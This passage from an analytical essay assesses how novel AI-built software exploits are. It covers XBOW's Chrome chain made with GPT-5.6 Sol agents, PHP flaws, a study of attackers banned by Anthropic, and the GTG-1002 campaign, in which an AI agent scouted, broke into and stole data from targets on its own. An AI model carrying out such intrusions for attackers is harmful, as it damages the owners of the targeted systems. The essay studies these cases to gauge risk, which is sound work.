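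The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how people and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shared the work. The agents looked for flaws in Chrome's code, tested hypotheses, wrote proofs of concept and produced a first version of the exploit. People picked the targets, gave the agents background information, questioned their results and chose which parts to combine. Dolan-Gavitt, who built the winning chain with the agents, split the work into parallel campaigns with narrow goals instead of asking one agent for a finished attack.

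This division of labour makes it hard to credit the chain to either the person or the agents. The person decided which flaws to combine, and a new combination depends on that decision. But the agents must have supplied much of the detailed understanding of each flaw and done nearly all of the tedious work.

The six days are less surprising given XBOW's earlier results. The company had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months, or 24 to 36 months of one person's work. Even allowing generously for XBOW's preparation, AI saved a lot of labour, but the comparison with a human team implies that people could have built a chain like this without it.

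The agents' ability to produce alternatives mattered too. One version of the chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of its flaws. XBOW had built the exploit in interchangeable parts and had backups ready, so it replaced the affected part. If each candidate part has a 50% chance of being unusable, a three-stage chain works 12.5% of the time with one candidate per stage and 67% of the time with three independent candidates per stage. Someone with the budget to prepare many parts can therefore build a robust chain without any part being especially original. XBOW's usage logs put the AI charges for the six days at about $40,000.

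The chain also helps in interpreting benchmark scores, because it shows that a model that fails on most assigned flaws can still contribute to a serious attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on OpenAI's test with recent V8 flaws, but in that test OpenAI chose the flaws and the model worked alone. XBOW could abandon unpromising flaws, and an expert directed the agents.

All three flaws came from familiar kinds of component and at least two were memory errors, so on the public evidence the chain belongs at the second level of novelty. The most original part may be how control passes from one flaw to the next, which Dolan-Gavitt treats as a separate subject. A Chrome specialist could judge better than a journalist whether anyone had joined such components that way before.

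Another October case involved a less ambitious target, PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The PHP project shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. A crisis of this sort doesn't require a new technique, because a new instance of a known bug class in widely used code is enough. It is hard to tell where the ideas came from without a breakdown of what the researchers and the models each contributed.

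### What attackers have done with AI

Companies and researchers built all of these exploits to find and fix flaws. Criminals and spies have different aims and generally weaker models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched what each account's user did with AI to methods in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE.

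Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 actions, and every one fitted an existing category. This shows that attackers were pursuing familiar goals by familiar general means, but the study could not have detected a new exploitation technique because the categories are so broad. One of them, the exploitation of remote services, would cover both a textbook attack and an entirely original one. The researchers also selected accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to map to the categories.

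Most of the activity was preparation. About 560 of the 832 users developed malware with AI, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. This fits Heelan's distinction between offline work and work on a live network. The balance may be changing. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

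The user with the highest risk score was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group whose espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 catalogued techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk users used more than 30. Many of its tools were open-source programs that professional testers use.

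According to Guru and colleagues, the attack was new in that an AI agent linked its stages. The agent scouted targets, exploited them, moved through their networks and stole data, deciding for itself what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for this linking, and they think it should. In attack-planning terms, the agent took over choosing and ordering actions from an existing library. That changes how many targets a small group can attack at once, but defenders already knew each step. The campaign therefore counts as a new combination of known techniques at most, even though it was a new way of running an operation.

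The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught using its own models. A skilled group that evaded detection, or ran a model on its own computers, would not appear in it. The study period also ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the attackers it describes had models far less capable of building exploits.

### The cases by level

The table places each case at the highest level that the public evidence supports. It includes two cases from earlier sections, and FORCEDENTRY for comparison.

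| Case | Who built it | Level | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Researchers with AI models | At least 1 | Who or what had the ideas |
| Safari, Android, Windows and Linux attacks, October | Unreleased Anthropic model | At least 1 | Methods and human role, especially for Linux |
| FreeBSD server takeover | Mythos Preview | 1 for the flaw, at most 2 for the exploit | How closely the flaw matches an older one |
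| Linux chains, April | Mythos Preview | 2 | Details withheld in April |
| Browser attacks, April | Mythos Preview with researchers | 2 | Details withheld in April, and human role |
| Two exploits for old Linux flaws | Mythos Preview | 2 | No verdict from kernel specialists |
| Four-flaw Chrome chain | Unreleased Anthropic model | 2 | Human role |
| Three-flaw Chrome chain | XBOW researchers with GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | Whether the links between flaws were new |
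| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Attackers with Claude | At most 2 | Based on Anthropic's own investigation |
| Hardest QuickJS task | GPT-5.2 | 2, possibly 3 | Professionals may already know the approach |
| Near-deterministic V8 exploit | Mythos Preview | 3 | Two experts had already considered the plan |
| FORCEDENTRY | People | 3 | |

None of the cases involves a new bug class or a general bypass of a mitigation. The two strongest candidates for a new technique both come from experiments where an outside expert closely examined the model's work. This may be a coincidence, or new techniques may be more common than they appear in the table and be missed without close examination.

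The cases in the table are not a representative sample. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, XBOW sells automated security testing, and all three benefit from publishing impressive successes. They rarely publish failed attempts, which are needed to calculate how often an agent produces anything original. An impressive exploit also doesn't necessarily contain a new idea. A web page that takes over a computer makes a better demonstration than an unfamiliar way of corrupting memory, even if specialists would find the memory technique more interesting.

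Responsible disclosure, however, favors publishing individual flaws over new techniques. A vendor can fix an individual flaw in weeks, and the finder can then describe it safely. A technique that defeats a common mitigation could threaten many programs for years, so a careful company might keep it secret for much longer. Attackers would also keep it secret for as long as it worked. The most original exploits are therefore the least likely to appear in a table like this, whether people or AI agents built them.
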